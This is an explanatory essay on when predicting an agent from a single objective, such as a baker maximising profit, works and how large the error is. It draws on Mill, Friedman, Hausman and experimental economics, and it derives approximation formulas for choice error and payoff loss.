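# Predicting an agent from one objective when it has several: when the simplification works and how wrong it can be

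## What does it mean to model an agent by a single objective?

A single-objective model predicts an agent's choices as if the agent pursued only one specified thing, such as money, food or safety. The agent may be a person, a firm, an animal or a computer program. The best-known example is "economic man", who pursues wealth. Few people who use such models believe that the agent really has only one objective. John Stuart Mill, an early defender of economic man, allowed for some lesser motives such as aversion to labour, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Economics*. The practical questions are when the simplification does little harm to predictions and how large the error is otherwise.

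### A baker and her price

Take a baker whose loaves cost her 2 dollars each to make. At a price of p dollars her customers buy 10 − p loaves: four loaves at a price of 6, none at a price of 10. She earns p − 2 on each loaf, so her profit is

(p − 2)(10 − p).

An economist who assumes that the seller cares only about profit looks for the price that maximizes it. A higher price brings in more per loaf but drives some customers away. At price p, her profit is −p² + 12p − 20, which rises until p = 6 and then falls. So the economist predicts that the seller will charge 6 dollars, sell four loaves and earn 4 dollars on each, for a profit of 16 dollars.

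Now suppose that she also cares how her customers fare. Economists usually measure this by the customers' surplus, which is the most that each buyer would have paid for a loaf minus what the buyer did pay, summed over all the loaves sold. With this demand the surplus is a triangle, 10 − p loaves wide and 10 − p dollars high, so it equals (10 − p)²/2. At a price of 6 that is 8 dollars, and it grows as the price falls. If the baker counts a dollar of her customers' surplus as worth w dollars of her own profit, she picks the price that maximises

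(p − 2)(10 − p) + w(10 − p)²/2.

When w is zero, the second term drops out and the economist's model is exactly right. When w is above zero, her price differs from 6 by an amount that depends on w.

An *objective* is something that an agent's choices tend to promote, whether or not the agent thinks about it. The baker has two. The economist takes profit to be her *dominant objective*, the one that most influences her choices. Her customers' surplus is a *neglected objective*, one that influences her choices but that the model leaves out. The *weight* w is how much one unit of the neglected objective counts relative to one unit of the dominant one.

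There are two ways to measure how wrong the prediction is. Suppose the baker actually charges 4 dollars. The *choice error* is the distance between the predicted action and the actual one, which here is 2 dollars. The *payoff loss* is the amount of the dominant objective she gives up by departing from the prediction. At 4 dollars she sells six loaves and earns 2 dollars on each, for a total of 12 dollars, which is 4 dollars less than she would earn at the predicted price. Her customers will care about the choice error and her bank about the payoff loss, and a model can do well by one measure and badly by the other.

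The last basic term is the *domain*, the range of situations for which someone claims the prediction. The economist might claim it for ordinary weeks in this town but not for the week after a flood. Which objective dominates can change with the domain. In 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth made it the first principle of economics that self-interest alone moves every agent, yet in the same book he described the real person of his century as "an impure egoist, a mixed utilitarian". Sen (1977), in *Rational Fools*, thinks Edgeworth built on a premise he believed false partly because of the domain he had in mind, war and contract, where he thought moral considerations had no appreciable force. Sen is unconvinced even about contract, because the only alternative to self-interest that Edgeworth considered was concern for everybody's welfare. People also have loyalties to groups in between, such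 as family, friends, colleagues and social class, and Sen thinks it hard to deny that some of these matter when people negotiate.

### Form and content

A single-objective model is a claim about the content of an agent's choices, meaning what they promote. "The baker pursues only profit" is a claim of this kind. It is very different from "the baker maximises her utility", which is about the form of her choices, meaning whether they fit together.

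In modern economics, to say that an agent maximises utility is to claim only that she can rank her options consistently. The philosopher Daniel Hausman illustrates this in *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* with a woman named Jill, who writes her options on lined paper, putting better ones on higher rows and equally good ones on the same row. If she can place every option, and none belongs on two rows, then any assignment of numbers to rows that increases up the page is a utility function for her. The numbers record her ranking, not an amount of pleasure or of anything else she tries to accumulate, so calling her a utility maximiser leaves open what she likes. A baker who combines profit, kindness and local pride in a consistent way is a utility maximiser in this sense, and so is a miser.

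Sen shows how the two claims get confused. An observer sees someone choose x over y, says that the person prefers x, and defines the person's utility as a number that is higher for whatever they prefer. By that definition, anyone whose choices are consistent maximises their own utility, including what Sen calls "a raving altruist". If the observer then reads "own utility" as "self-interest", selfishness seems to follow from consistency, although the observer has learned nothing about the person's motives.

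In *Giving According to GARP*, Andreoni and Miller (2002) tested both claims on the same people. They gave 176 economics students a series of tasks in which each student divided tokens with an anonymous partner. The value of a token varied by task. In one, it was worth three points to a student who kept it and one point to the partner, and in another these values were reversed. Each point was worth ten cents, and the experimenters paid out one task at random. Because the terms changed, students had many chances to contradict themselves, such as by choosing division A over division B in one task and later choosing B when they could have had A with tokens left over.

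Eighteen students contradicted themselves at least once, but only three did so severely by the threshold that Andreoni and Miller adopted. Some utility function therefore fit the choices of about 98 percent of the students, which supports the claim about form. By comparison, 78 percent of random choosers broke the consistency conditions in a simulation of the eight-task version. The results did not support the claim that the students pursued only their own money. Just 40 of the 176 did so throughout, and when Andreoni and Miller sorted every student into the nearest of three types, fewer than half were classified as selfish.

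*Altruistic Preferences in the Dictator Game* (Xue and Ohtsubo, 2020) repeated the experiment in Japan with two groups, of 78 and 58 students. In the two groups, 85 and 81 percent of students never contradicted themselves, and the selfish type accounted for about 16 and 33 percent. Xue and Ohtsubo caution that a student who always splits the money equally out of habit will also look perfectly consistent, so consistent choices do not prove that a student was weighing one thing against another.

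Consistency alone also predicts very little. If the economist knows only that the baker maximises some utility function, she cannot predict the price. She got 6 dollars from the assumption about profit, together with the demand and the cost.

The opposite mistake is to infer a second objective from every failed prediction. *Rational != Self-interested* (2014), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, describes self-interest as an end and rationality as a means, and notes that people can pursue selfish ends irrationally. A baker who wants only profit may overestimate demand and charge 7 dollars. Her choice error is 1 dollar, even though the model has left out none of her objectives.

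*Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon's Nobel lecture (1978), describes a real case of this sort. In the 1930s Simon studied Milwaukee's playgrounds, which two public agencies ran together. The heads of the agencies seemed to agree on the programme's aims, but they kept quarrelling over how to divide spending between upkeep and play supervisors. According to Simon, they could not settle this by comparing what an extra dollar would achieve in each use, because they had no way to measure that.

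### How objectives combine

To predict how the second objective affects her price, the economist also needs to know how the baker combines it with profit. There are at least four ways to combine them.

The formula with w is a **weighted sum**. A dollar of customers' surplus always counts as much as w dollars of profit, however rich or poor either side is. Eleven of Andreoni and Miller's students behaved as if they added their own earnings to their partner's with equal weight. They allocated all the tokens to whichever person would get more points from them. An observer who had watched only the tasks in which a token was worth more to the student would have seen these students keep everything and taken them for complete egoists.

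Another baker might treat profit as **a minimum she must reach**. Say she needs 12 dollars to cover the rent and, once she has it, wants bread to be as cheap as possible. She charges 4 dollars, the lowest price that brings in 12. Simon called this *satisficing*, or settling for good enough. TheorizeIt's *Administrative behavior, theory of* describes how it applies to firms, which must reach some critical level of profit and then give priority to other goals.

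A baker with a weighted sum might also charge 4 dollars, for a suitable w, so a single observed price cannot distinguish the two, but a rise in the rent can. If the rent goes up to 15 dollars, the baker with the limit has to raise her price to 5. The baker with the weighted sum has no reason to change hers, provided she stays in business, because she owes the same rent at every price.

Under **a strict order of priority**, the lower objective matters only when the higher one is tied. Hausman's example is Helen, who ranks cars by fuel efficiency and considers acceleration only when choosing between equally efficient ones. A baker who put profit first in this way would charge 6 dollars, as the economist predicts. If she could charge only 5 or 7 dollars, each of which yields a profit of 15, she would choose 5 for her customers' sake. No positive weight w describes her, because she wouldn't give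 up a cent of profit for any gain to her customers, however large. Hausman points out that when the options vary continuously, such an ordering violates one of the conditions behind the standard theorem on utility functions, so Helen can be consistent and still have no continuous utility function.

Finally, **the importance of one objective can depend on how well another is met**. Twenty-five of Andreoni and Miller's students always gave both people equal earnings, as if they cared only about whichever person had less. If the partner has 5 dollars, such a student sees no benefit in raising their own earnings from 5 dollars to 6. If the partner has 10, the same extra dollar counts in full. The same would be true of the baker if she worried about her customers in good months and forgot them in bad ones, because w would then change with her profit. *Separability* rules this out by requiring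 that the agent's ranking of options on one objective not depend on how it stands on the others. A weighted sum with a fixed w satisfies this condition.

### What the model is supposed to predict

Whether the model works depends on what it is supposed to predict. The economist may want to predict the baker's exact price, whether she will raise or lower it when conditions change, or the average price across many bakers.

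Suppose flour becomes more expensive and a loaf now costs 3 dollars to make. The profit model predicts that a baker will raise her price from 6 dollars to 6.50. A baker who keeps her bread cheap for her customers' sake might instead go from 5 dollars to 5.60, in which case the model is wrong about both prices but right that the price increases. If a baker charges 6 dollars because her mother always did, the model predicts her original price exactly but is wrong about the increase, because she keeps charging 6 dollars after flour becomes more expensive.

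The direction of a change in behaviour is often easier to predict than an exact choice, sometimes for reasons that have little to do with the agent's objective. Simon quotes Gary Becker, an economist friendly to the standard theory, on the rule that people buy less of a thing when its price rises. Becker showed in 1962 that this happens largely because the price change alters what people can afford, and that many decision rules, including irrational ones, produce the same result. A model that assumes utility maximisation will therefore usually predict correctly whether demand rises or falls, but this success is weak evidence that people maximise anything. Simon also argued that nobody had directly observed firms setting their output where marginal cost equals marginal revenue, as exact profit maximisation implies.

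Simon also complained that economists had chosen to predict what suited their theory. Milton Friedman held that a theory is realistic enough if its predictions are good enough for the purpose at hand. Simon said the purpose was nearly always to explain totals for whole markets, and that economists then dismissed evidence about how particular firms decide. That evidence was available, since researchers could observe decisions inside firms. Friedman's standard seems reasonable as far as it goes, but a model that meets it for market totals may still fail it for the price at one shop.

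A model can predict average behaviour well and still be wrong about individuals. When a token was worth the same to both people, Andreoni and Miller's students gave away 23 percent of their money on average, very close to what earlier experimenters had found. A model in which everyone gives 23 percent would predict the average almost perfectly, but its prediction would be too high for the students who kept everything and too low for those who split the money equally. Andreoni makes the general point in his lecture slides, *Preferences for Altrusim*, that success in predicting aggregate behaviour may not help anyone understand individual preferences.

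By contrast, the model in which students care only about their own money predicts that they will give nothing. It misses the average gift by 23 percentage points but is exactly right about 40 students. Averaging over more students would not remove the error, because errors cancel only when some people give more than predicted and others give less, and nobody could give less than nothing.

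## Why should studying one motive at a time work at all?

Nineteenth-century economists knew that people want things other than money. Mill wrote in *Essays on Some Unsettled Questions of Political Economy* (1844) that no political economist "was ever so absurd as to suppose" that people really prefer more wealth to less in every case. He still thought economists should reason as if they did, and his argument for this remains the usual starting point for defending single-objective models.

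### Mill's argument

Most effects have several causes acting at once, and Mill held that nobody can predict the joint effect without knowing what each cause would do alone. Astronomers could explain a planet's orbit only once they knew the laws of both the force that pulls it inward and the force that carries it onward. Mill thought the same was true of human conduct, so that to judge how someone will act under many desires, we must know how they would act under each one alone.

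To choose which desire to start with, an economist needs Mill's next premise, that some areas of life have a "main and acknowledged end", which in business is wealth. Mill granted that perhaps no action is free of impulses other than the desire for wealth, and he made no claim about conduct in which wealth is not the main aim. Within business, though, the economist treats wealth as the only end. Mill called this the nearest to the truth "of all hypotheses equally simple". The economist then corrects the result for any other motive that can be shown to interfere in a particular case.

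"Nearest to the truth" is a comparison, so the nearest model can still be wrong. Suppose the baker values a dollar of her customers' surplus at 40 cents of her own profit, so that w is 0.4. Her best price is then 5 dollars. An economist who may use only one objective can choose profit, which predicts 6 dollars, or customers' surplus, which predicts zero, because a baker who cared about nothing else would give her bread away. The profit model is off by 1 dollar and the surplus model by 5, so Mill is right that profit comes nearer to the truth for this baker.

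If w is 0.9, she still values her own dollar above a customer's, but her best price is about 2.73 dollars, which is closer to zero than to 6. The objective with the larger weight is therefore not always the one that predicts best on its own. Mill's premise holds only if the "main" end means the one with the most influence on what she does, and the economist can't infer that from what she says she values most. Even then, the best one-objective model may predict poorly, and at this price both models are badly wrong.

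### The two motives he kept

Mill left two lesser motives in his economic man: aversion to labour and the desire to enjoy costly indulgences now. He wrote that other desires conflict with the pursuit of wealth occasionally, but these two accompany it always "as a drag, or impediment".

Whether the economist should leave a motive out therefore depends on how constantly it acts. The economist can leave out a motive that interferes only now and then, and correct for it when it appears. If a motive interferes every time, leaving it out makes every prediction wrong in the same direction, and putting it in the model is simpler than making the same correction in every case. For example, if the baker dislikes making each loaf as much as losing a dollar, the economist can add a dollar to her cost per loaf, which raises the predicted price to 6.50 dollars, just as more expensive flour did. Her taste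 for present luxuries has no obvious bearing on this week's price, but it would matter in predicting how soon she will save up for a second oven.

Mill also accepted some corrections because they were large. For example, he thought the principle of population was too important in practice to leave out of economics textbooks, although he admitted that including it departed from strict scientific order.

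By the same rule, the customers' surplus might belong in the model too. A village baker who knows everyone she serves may think of them every time she sets a price, but she might hardly think of them if she ran a railway kiosk. Mill made a similar point about shopkeepers in *A System of Logic*, his later treatise on scientific method. He complained that English economists had seldom learned that shopkeepers might care more about their ease or vanity than their gain, though anyone who knew the habits of continental Europe could have told them so. A model whose constant motives are right for London could therefore be wrong for a French town.

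Mill argued that economists shouldn't try to include every motive, because uncertainty grows at an accelerating rate as one calculates with more causes. He pointed out that scientists could not calculate exactly how even three bodies move under one another's gravity, and a society contains far more than three influences. He therefore wanted to limit general theories to the parts of social life that depend mainly, and in the first instance, on a few causes.

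### Disturbing causes

A *disturbing cause* is a circumstance or motive outside the model that changes the result in a particular case. Mill compared disturbing causes to friction in mechanics. Engineers may at first subtract a guessed amount for friction from the theoretical result, but once they learn the laws of friction, they can calculate its effect as accurately as any other. Mill expected the same in economics. An economist who starts by taking "about a dollar" off the predicted price of bread in friendly villages might eventually estimate w and calculate the deduction for each village.

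Mill distinguished disturbing causes that work through the desire for wealth itself from those that work through some other part of human nature. Either kind could affect the baker's price. Suppose she doesn't care about her customers, but people who come in for bread also buy cakes, and each loaf sold brings her an average of 2 dollars of profit on cakes. That profit cancels the cost of the loaf, so she maximises p(10 − p), and her best price is 5 dollars. The baker who does care about her customers, with a w of 0.4, charges the same price. An economist can account for the cakes by adding their profit to the model. To account for kindness, he needs knowledge from outside economics, and Mill warned that someone who has studied only economics will fail when he tries to apply it to such a case.

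He also objected to calling these cases exceptions. Gravity pulls on a rising balloon as it does on everything else, and the air slows every falling stone too. Mill said that economists, like physicists, should state their laws as *tendencies*, meaning that a cause pushes in a certain direction with a certain strength, whether or not the push prevails. The kind baker fits this description. At 5 dollars, raising her price by a cent would bring her about 2 cents more profit, but it would also cost her customers about 5 cents, which she counts as 2 cents of her own. Her desire for profit still pushes her to raise the price, and her concern for her customers exactly balances it.

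### Do motives add up?

Studying one motive at a time depends on being able to find each motive's effect separately and then combine the effects. Mill explained when that is possible in *Of the Composition of Causes*, a chapter of his *System of Logic*. If one force drives a body north and another drives it east, the body ends up exactly where it would have been had the forces acted one after the other. Anyone who knows the law of each force can therefore calculate their combined effect. Mill called this the composition of causes.

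Chemistry is different. Hydrogen and oxygen combine to make water, which has properties that neither gas has. The taste of sugar of lead is not the sum of the tastes of lead and acetic acid, which combine to make it. In such cases, a chemist who knows everything about each ingredient separately still can't predict what they do together, at least until someone has tried the combination. Sometimes even increasing a single cause can change the kind of effect it has. In Mill's example, a certain quantity of heat may only expand a body, while double that quantity melts it and triple decomposes it.

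An economist can study the desire for profit alone and correct for other motives later if motives combine like forces, but studying it alone may not help if they combine like chemicals. Mill was confident that motives mostly combine like forces. Elsewhere in the *Logic*, he called the composition of causes "the universal law" of social phenomena, arguing that bringing people together does not turn them into another substance with different properties.

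That argument seems to me to be about the wrong thing.

It concerns how the actions of different people combine, whereas a prediction about the baker depends on how different motives combine within one person. Mill was less sure about the second question. In his chapter on the laws of mind he allowed for a "mental chemistry", in which simple ideas blend into a complex one that is not their sum, much as rapidly alternating colours produce a sensation of white. He extended this to motives, describing a complex passion that forms from several elementary impulses and is unlike any of them. Once such a passion exists, it may well combine with other motives in the ordinary way, but an economist could not have predicted it from the impulses.

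Even without any mental chemistry, the changes that two motives would each produce alone may not add up to the change they produce together. Suppose a baker cares about her customers, with a w of 0.4, and also finds each loaf a dollar's worth of trouble to make. Kindness alone would lower her price from 6 dollars to 5, and aversion to labour alone would raise it from 6 to 6.50. Adding the two changes gives 5.50, but her best price is a little over 5.60. Her dislike of the work leads her to sell fewer loaves, so a price cut helps fewer people and appeals to her less. The pushes on her price at any given moment still add up, as Mill's forces do.

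The baker who needs 12 dollars for the rent and then wants bread to be as cheap as possible departs further from the mechanical picture. She cares only about profit until she has made 12 dollars, and not at all about it after that. She is more like Mill's heated body, which obeys one law until it melts and another afterwards. Motives can also change one another. In some experiments, offering people money for a good deed made them less willing to do it.

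### The cause nobody noticed

Even if motives do add up, the economist still has to know what they are, and Mill thought this was where most of the danger lay. Someone who overlooks one cause may reason correctly from true premises about all the others and still reach a result that is worthless in the particular case. Careful reasoning doesn't prevent this and may even make it worse, because concentrating on one part of a subject draws attention away from the rest, and people tend to mistake a neat system for a true one. An economist who measures the baker's flour costs to a tenth of a cent will be more confident in the prediction of 6 dollars, even though it is still a dollar too high.

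Mill's remedy was to compare predictions with what happened in particular cases. A discrepancy is often the only sign that a cause is missing, and sometimes the missing cause is the most important one. In the *Logic*, Mill added that no two social situations are quite alike, so often the only case that really tests a prediction is the one it was made for, and by then it is too late for the test to be useful. He therefore recommended that economists check a theory about the future of a country's trade indirectly, by seeing whether it could have predicted the present and the past, before trusting it.

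For the baker, this means looking at her old prices. If she charged 5 dollars even in weeks when she had no cakes to sell, the cakes do not explain her low price. The check is only useful if the economist applies it strictly, because he can always invent a motive that fits a price after the fact. Mill required economists to prove that the causes they named had existed, or at least show good grounds for thinking so.

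### Must the assumptions be true?

Mill started from a motive that he believed people really had. Milton Friedman, in *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953), required only that a model's predictions be good enough. He observed that one could predict where leaves grow on a tree by supposing that each leaf seeks as much sunlight as possible, though leaves don't seek anything. On this view, the baker's worry about her neighbours is no objection to the profit model.

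Friedman also argued that the profit model should predict well because firms that stray far from maximising profit tend to go out of business, whatever their owners intend. How much this helps depends on how much profit a firm can give up and still survive. The kind baker earns 15 dollars before rent when she charges 5 dollars, against 16 at the profit-maximising price. If the rent is 15.50 dollars, she has to raise her price or close, and the profit model will be nearly right about whoever remains. If the rent is 10 dollars, she can keep charging 5 for as long as she likes.

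Daniel Hausman compared Friedman's advice to buying a used car after a test drive without looking under the hood. The test drive matters most, but it covers only some roads, and a look at the engine helps the buyer judge how the car will do on others. A profit model that has predicted the baker's prices for a year may fail when a flood hits the village, and an economist who knew that she cares about her neighbours would have some warning.

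Friedman claimed that "the more significant the theory, the more unrealistic the assumptions". Musgrave (1981), in *‘Unreal Assumptions’ in Economic Theory*, traced this claim to a failure to distinguish three types of assumption. For example, one might assume that the baker doesn't care about her customers.

If it is a *negligibility assumption*, the economist means that her concern makes too little difference to matter. This is true for most purposes when w is 0.01, which makes her best price about 5.98 dollars, but it is false when w is 0.4. Understood this way, the assumption is a claim about the size of an effect, and a good theory needs that claim to be correct.

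A *domain assumption* specifies where a theory applies. With this kind of assumption, the economist claims only that bakers who don't care about their customers will charge 6 dollars, so a kind baker who charges 5 is not evidence against the theory. But the fewer bakers who fit the description, the less the theory covers, which is the reverse of Friedman's dictum. The economist also needs a way to recognise an uncaring baker other than by her price, because otherwise no price could count against the theory.

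As a *heuristic assumption*, it simplifies the reasoning. The economist works out the price without kindness, then corrects it for kindness. It is fair to ask for the corrected price, since testing the initial figure of 6 dollars would be premature. Mill's method combines the last two types, since he confined economics to certain departments of life and then told economists to correct the results. It is a problem when someone switches between types to defend a failed prediction, presenting 6 dollars as a forecast and then calling it a first approximation once the baker charges 5.

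Hausman's *The Inexact and Separate Science of Economics* (1992) gives conditions under which economists may keep a law that has obvious failures. Roughly, the law should hold in most cases once they allow for known interferences, it should become more accurate as they add qualifications, and they should be able to attribute its failures to particular interferences. "Bakers maximise profit, other things being equal" could meet these conditions. If a baker charges 5 dollars, too little to maximise profit, and the economist has independent evidence of her kindness, kindness can explain the failure. If she charges 7, which is too much, the economist has to look for another explanation, such as a mistake about demand. Hausman was more critical of the ambition to keep economics *separate*, with one small set of causes accounting for its whole subject. An economist committed to that will be slow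 to consider kindness as an explanation.

In *Nature's Capacities and Their Measurement* (1989), the philosopher of science Nancy Cartwright defended a version of Mill's tendencies, which she called capacities. But she stressed that an experiment on an isolated cause is informative about other settings only if the cause makes a stable contribution there too. This is the premise Mill needed most, and it requires separate evidence. In one of her earlier examples, an acid can kill and so can an alkali, but someone who swallows both may survive. Mill came close to the same worry when he wrote that a cause with a particular tendency in one society may not have exactly the same tendency in another.

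Imagine that the baker spends a month at the railway kiosk, with the same costs and demand but only strangers to serve, and charges 6 dollars. The economist has now isolated her desire for profit. Back in the village she charges 5. Perhaps she wants profit as much as ever but charges less out of concern for her neighbours. Or perhaps, among neighbours, she doesn't try to maximise profit and just adds a customary 3 dollars to the cost of a loaf. Both explanations allow for a price of 6 dollars at the kiosk, so the month there can't show which is right. A rise in the cost of flour would help distinguish them. If a loaf came to cost 3 dollars to make, she would charge a little over 5.60 in the village under the first explanation and 6 under the second.

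## How large is the error when the neglected objective is small?

An economist who ignores the baker's concern for her customers will predict her price almost exactly if w is 0.01 and very badly if w is 0.9. For values in between, he can estimate the error if he knows roughly how much she cares, how strongly that concern pulls on her price, and how fast her profit falls as the price moves away from 6 dollars. The estimate works for any agent who chooses a point on a continuous scale and adds up her objectives with fixed weights.

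### The basic result

Let f(x) be the amount of the dominant objective that the agent gets from choice x, and g(x) the amount of the neglected one. The agent picks the x that maximises f(x) + w·g(x). The model predicts x₀, which maximises f alone.

The slope f′ is the rate at which f rises as x increases, and f″ is the rate at which that slope changes. At a smooth peak, f′ is zero and f″ is negative. The larger the magnitude of f″, the sharper the peak.

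Since f is level at x₀, the agent gives up almost nothing of the dominant objective by taking a very small step away. The neglected objective usually isn't level there, so she gains by moving. Once she has moved a distance d, the slope of f is about f″·d, and it pulls her back. She stops where the two pulls cancel:

f″·d + w·g′ ≈ 0, so **d ≈ −w·g′/f″**.

This distance is the choice error. The payoff loss is how far down the hill she has come. Near its peak, a smooth curve drops by about |f″|·d²/2 over a distance d, and substituting for d gives

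**payoff loss ≈ w²·g′²/(2|f″|)**,

with every slope taken at the predicted choice. The error in behaviour is therefore proportional to w, and the loss is proportional to w squared. If w falls to a tenth of its value, so does the choice error, but the payoff loss falls to a hundredth.

For the baker, f″ is −2 at every price. At 6 dollars she sells four loaves, so each cent she adds to the price costs her customers 4 cents, and g′ is −4. The formulas say that her price will be 2w dollars too low for the model and that she will give up 4w² dollars of profit. Her exact price is

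p = (12 − 10w)/(2 − w),

which allows a comparison:

| w | Exact price | Price by the formula | Exact loss of profit | Loss by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.79 | 5.80 | 0.3% | 0.25% |
| 0.2 | 5.56 | 5.60 | 1.2% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 4.67 | 5.00 | 11% | 6% |
| 1 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 100% | 25% |

The formula is accurate to about a cent at w = 0.1 but useless at w = 1. A baker who counts her customers' dollars the same as her own sells at cost, while the formula predicts a price of 4 dollars. The lower her price, the more loaves she sells, and the more good she does by taking off another cent. The formula is wrong because it leaves this out and assumes that her concern for customers pushes the price down only as strongly as it does at 6 dollars.

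The economist can check for this problem by comparing w·g″ with f″. For the baker, g″ is 1, so w·g″ is 5 percent of the size of f″ when w is 0.1 and 50 percent when w is 1. He can correct for it by replacing f″ with f″ + w·g″ in the formula for d. This gives the baker's exact price because both of her objectives are quadratic, but for other agents it only improves the approximation.

The neglected objective gains much more than the dominant one loses. At w = 0.1, the baker gives up about 4 cents of profit, and her customers gain about 86 cents. When w is small, the gain is roughly 2/w times the loss, or about 20 times here.

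### Several decisions at once

Most agents make several connected decisions. If x is a list of choices, then g′ becomes the list of slopes of g with respect to each choice, written ∇g, and f″ becomes a square table H, which records how the slope of f in each choice changes with every other choice. The formulas keep their shape:

d ≈ −w·H⁻¹∇g, and payoff loss ≈ ½·w²·∇gᵀ(−H)⁻¹∇g.

The economist takes the rate at which the neglected objective changes with each choice, divides by the curvature of the dominant objective, and adjusts for how the choices affect one another. The choice errors are still proportional to w and the loss to w squared.

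A neglected objective can also change a decision that doesn't directly affect it. Suppose the baker also decides how much to spend on an oven that lowers her cost per loaf. Her customers care about the price of bread, not about her oven. But a kind baker sells more loaves, so a saving on each loaf is worth more to her, and she buys a better oven than the profit model predicts.

Second, a peak can be sharp in one direction and nearly flat in another, like a ridge. Profit might fall quickly if she changed her price alone but hardly at all if she opened and closed earlier by the same amount. Then even a slight preference for free evenings could change her opening hours a lot.

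### Predicting a change

Suppose that flour becomes so expensive that a loaf costs 4 dollars to make instead of 2. The profit model predicts that the price will rise from 6 dollars to 7. A baker with a w of 0.1 raises hers from 5.79 dollars to 6.84, an increase of 1.05. The model is wrong by 21 cents about her original price but by only 5 cents about the increase. Her kindness lowers her price by a similar amount before and after the change, so most of the error cancels when the economist subtracts one price from the other.

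The error in the predicted increase is smaller in cents than the error in the predicted price, but larger as a percentage. An error of 5 cents is about 5 percent of the increase, while 21 cents was under 4 percent of the price. At w = 0.5, the baker raises her price by 1.33, a third more than predicted. The error also cancels only if the neglected objective affects her decision about equally in both situations. If a baker thinks of her neighbours only when times are hard, and starts to do so just as flour becomes expensive, the model could be right about the old price and wrong about the increase.

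### Two options

The formulas assume that the agent can change her choice by small amounts. If she has only two options, the prediction is either right or wrong, and it is right as long as the predicted option's advantage on the dominant objective is larger than w times its disadvantage on the neglected one.

Suppose the baker charges only whole dollars and is deciding between $5 and $6. She earns $1 more at $6, and her customers are $4.50 better off at $5. She therefore charges $6 if w is below 1/4.5, or about 0.22, and $5 if w is above that. When w is 0.2, the profit model predicts her price exactly, though its prediction would be 44 cents too high if she could charge any price. When w is 0.25, its prediction is $1 too high.

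When two options are nearly tied on the dominant objective, even a tiny neglected objective can determine the choice, as it did for the baker who could charge only 5 or 7 dollars. Before ignoring a small objective in a yes-or-no decision, an economist should therefore check how close the options are on the dominant one.

The pattern in the basic result also holds across many such decisions. Suppose a thousand shopkeepers each choose between two options, the gaps in profit vary smoothly from shop to shop, and each shopkeeper would give up a few cents for the kinder option. The model is wrong only about those whose gap is smaller than that. If all the shopkeepers cared twice as much, the model would be wrong about twice as many of them, and those it was wrong about would give up twice as much profit on average. The number of wrong predictions is therefore proportional to w, and the total loss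 is proportional to w squared.

### Flat optima

The baker loses at most 1 percent of her profit, or 16 cents, if she charges anything between 5.60 and 6.40 dollars. The range is this wide because profit changes little near a smooth peak. An economist who has shown that departures from his predicted price would be expensive has shown that they will be rare, but he knows much less about what she will charge if he has shown only that 6 dollars is the most profitable price.

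Psychologists met this problem when they tried paying people to report their perceptions accurately. An experimenter pays more for better answers and assumes that the subject will give the best-paid one. Winterfeldt and Edwards (1973), in *Costs and Payoffs in Perceptual Research*, showed that such payments only weakly guide the subject whenever the answer, or the cutoff used to choose it, lies on a continuous scale, because an answer well away from the best one can earn almost as much. They wrote that researchers had rediscovered this "with dismay, perhaps a dozen times".

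An experimenter could ask someone how likely an event is and pay them 1 dollar minus the square of the error, counting the event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. An honest answer then earns the most on average. Someone who thinks the chance is 70 percent expects to earn 79 cents by saying so and 78 cents by saying 80 percent. Because the difference is only a cent, a slight wish to sound confident could easily move their answer by 10 percentage points.

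The same flatness weakened a well-known test of how households spend. The theory of permanent income says that people base their spending on what they expect to earn in the long run, not on what arrives each quarter. Cochrane (1989), in *The Sensitivity of Tests of the Intertemporal Allocation of Consumption*, calculated how much a consumer would lose by simply spending each quarter's income as it arrived. In the settings that popular tests assumed, the loss was typically less than 10 cents to a dollar per quarter. A household that fails the test may therefore care about almost exactly what the theory says but ignore losses of a few cents. Cochrane proposed that economists report the range of behaviour with trivial costs as "economic standard errors" around a prediction. For the baker, the prediction would be a price between 5.60 and 6.40, provided that she won't give up more than 1 percent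 of her profit.

With many decisions, the range can include very different outcomes. Energy planners often use models that find the cheapest way to meet a country's demand. Trutnevyte (2016), in *Does cost optimization approximate the real-world energy transition?*, applied one to the British electricity system from 1990 to 2014. She used historical figures for demand and for most costs, so that errors in forecasting these would not explain a mismatch. The real system cost between 9 and 23 percent more than the cheapest one, depending on her assumptions, and she concluded that minimising cost did not approximate what happened. She also used the model to generate 500 alternatives that cost somewhat more than the minimum. Earlier studies of this kind had found that allowing a small increase in total cost makes a very diverse set of energy systems possible.

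The 9 to 23 percent reflects more than neglected objectives. The model used all future costs as inputs and minimized cost for the whole country, while real companies made separate decisions without knowing what gas would cost ten years later. Even companies that cared only about cost would have missed the minimum. Still, the result suggests that 1 percent can be far too small an allowance. In earlier interviews by Trutnevyte and colleagues in Switzerland, stakeholders said they would accept a system that cost 30 percent more if it served other goals, such as protecting the environment or making the country less dependent on foreign energy. Trutnevyte acknowledged that people may say they would accept higher costs than they would in practice.

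Adding the second objective to the model doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Trutnevyte cites a study that looked for the best vehicle mixes by both cost and carbon emissions. Mixes up to 0.5 percent worse on one of these measures varied more than the best mixes did.

### Small errors that add up

The baker's lesser motives can each be negligible alone but matter together. Suppose that ten motives would each lower her price by 10 cents. Any one of them alone would cost her a cent of profit. Together they would lower the price by about a dollar and cost her about a dollar, a hundred times as much. If each motive were independently as likely to raise the price as to lower it, their effects would partly cancel, leaving a typical error of about 32 cents and an average loss of 10 cents. The size of the error therefore depends on whether the neglected motives tend to move the price in the same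 direction. For a shopkeeper, kindness, fear of complaints and a wish to be popular all favour lower prices.

The same is true across people. If every baker in a large town has a w of 0.1, each gives up only 0.3 percent of her profit, but bread is 3.5 percent cheaper throughout the town and people buy 5 percent more of it.

George Akerlof and Janet Yellen made this point about whole economies in 1985. They called behaviour *near-rational* if the agent's loss from not responding optimally to a shock is only proportional to the square of the shock's size. For a 5 percent shock, the loss is on the order of 0.05 squared, or a quarter of a percent. In their model, firms have some power over their prices and pay wages above the usual level because better-paid workers produce more. If all firms maximised profit, a change in the money supply would change prices but not output. But if some firms follow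 a near-rational rule of thumb, output changes roughly in proportion to the shock, a much larger effect than the small loss to those firms.

Jones and Stock (1987), in *Demand Disturbances and Aggregate Fluctuations*, found that this result doesn't depend on market power or on unusually high wages. In their model, firms compete for customers and workers, and one type of firm hires more people whenever demand rises, without checking whether the extra workers are worth their wages. This extra hiring pushes wages up, so the maximising firms hire fewer people, but total employment still rises. The rule-following firm's loss of profit follows the same payoff-loss formula as before, with the number of workers in place of the price of bread. It equals half the square of the firm's hiring error, times the price of its product, times the rate at which extra workers become less productive.

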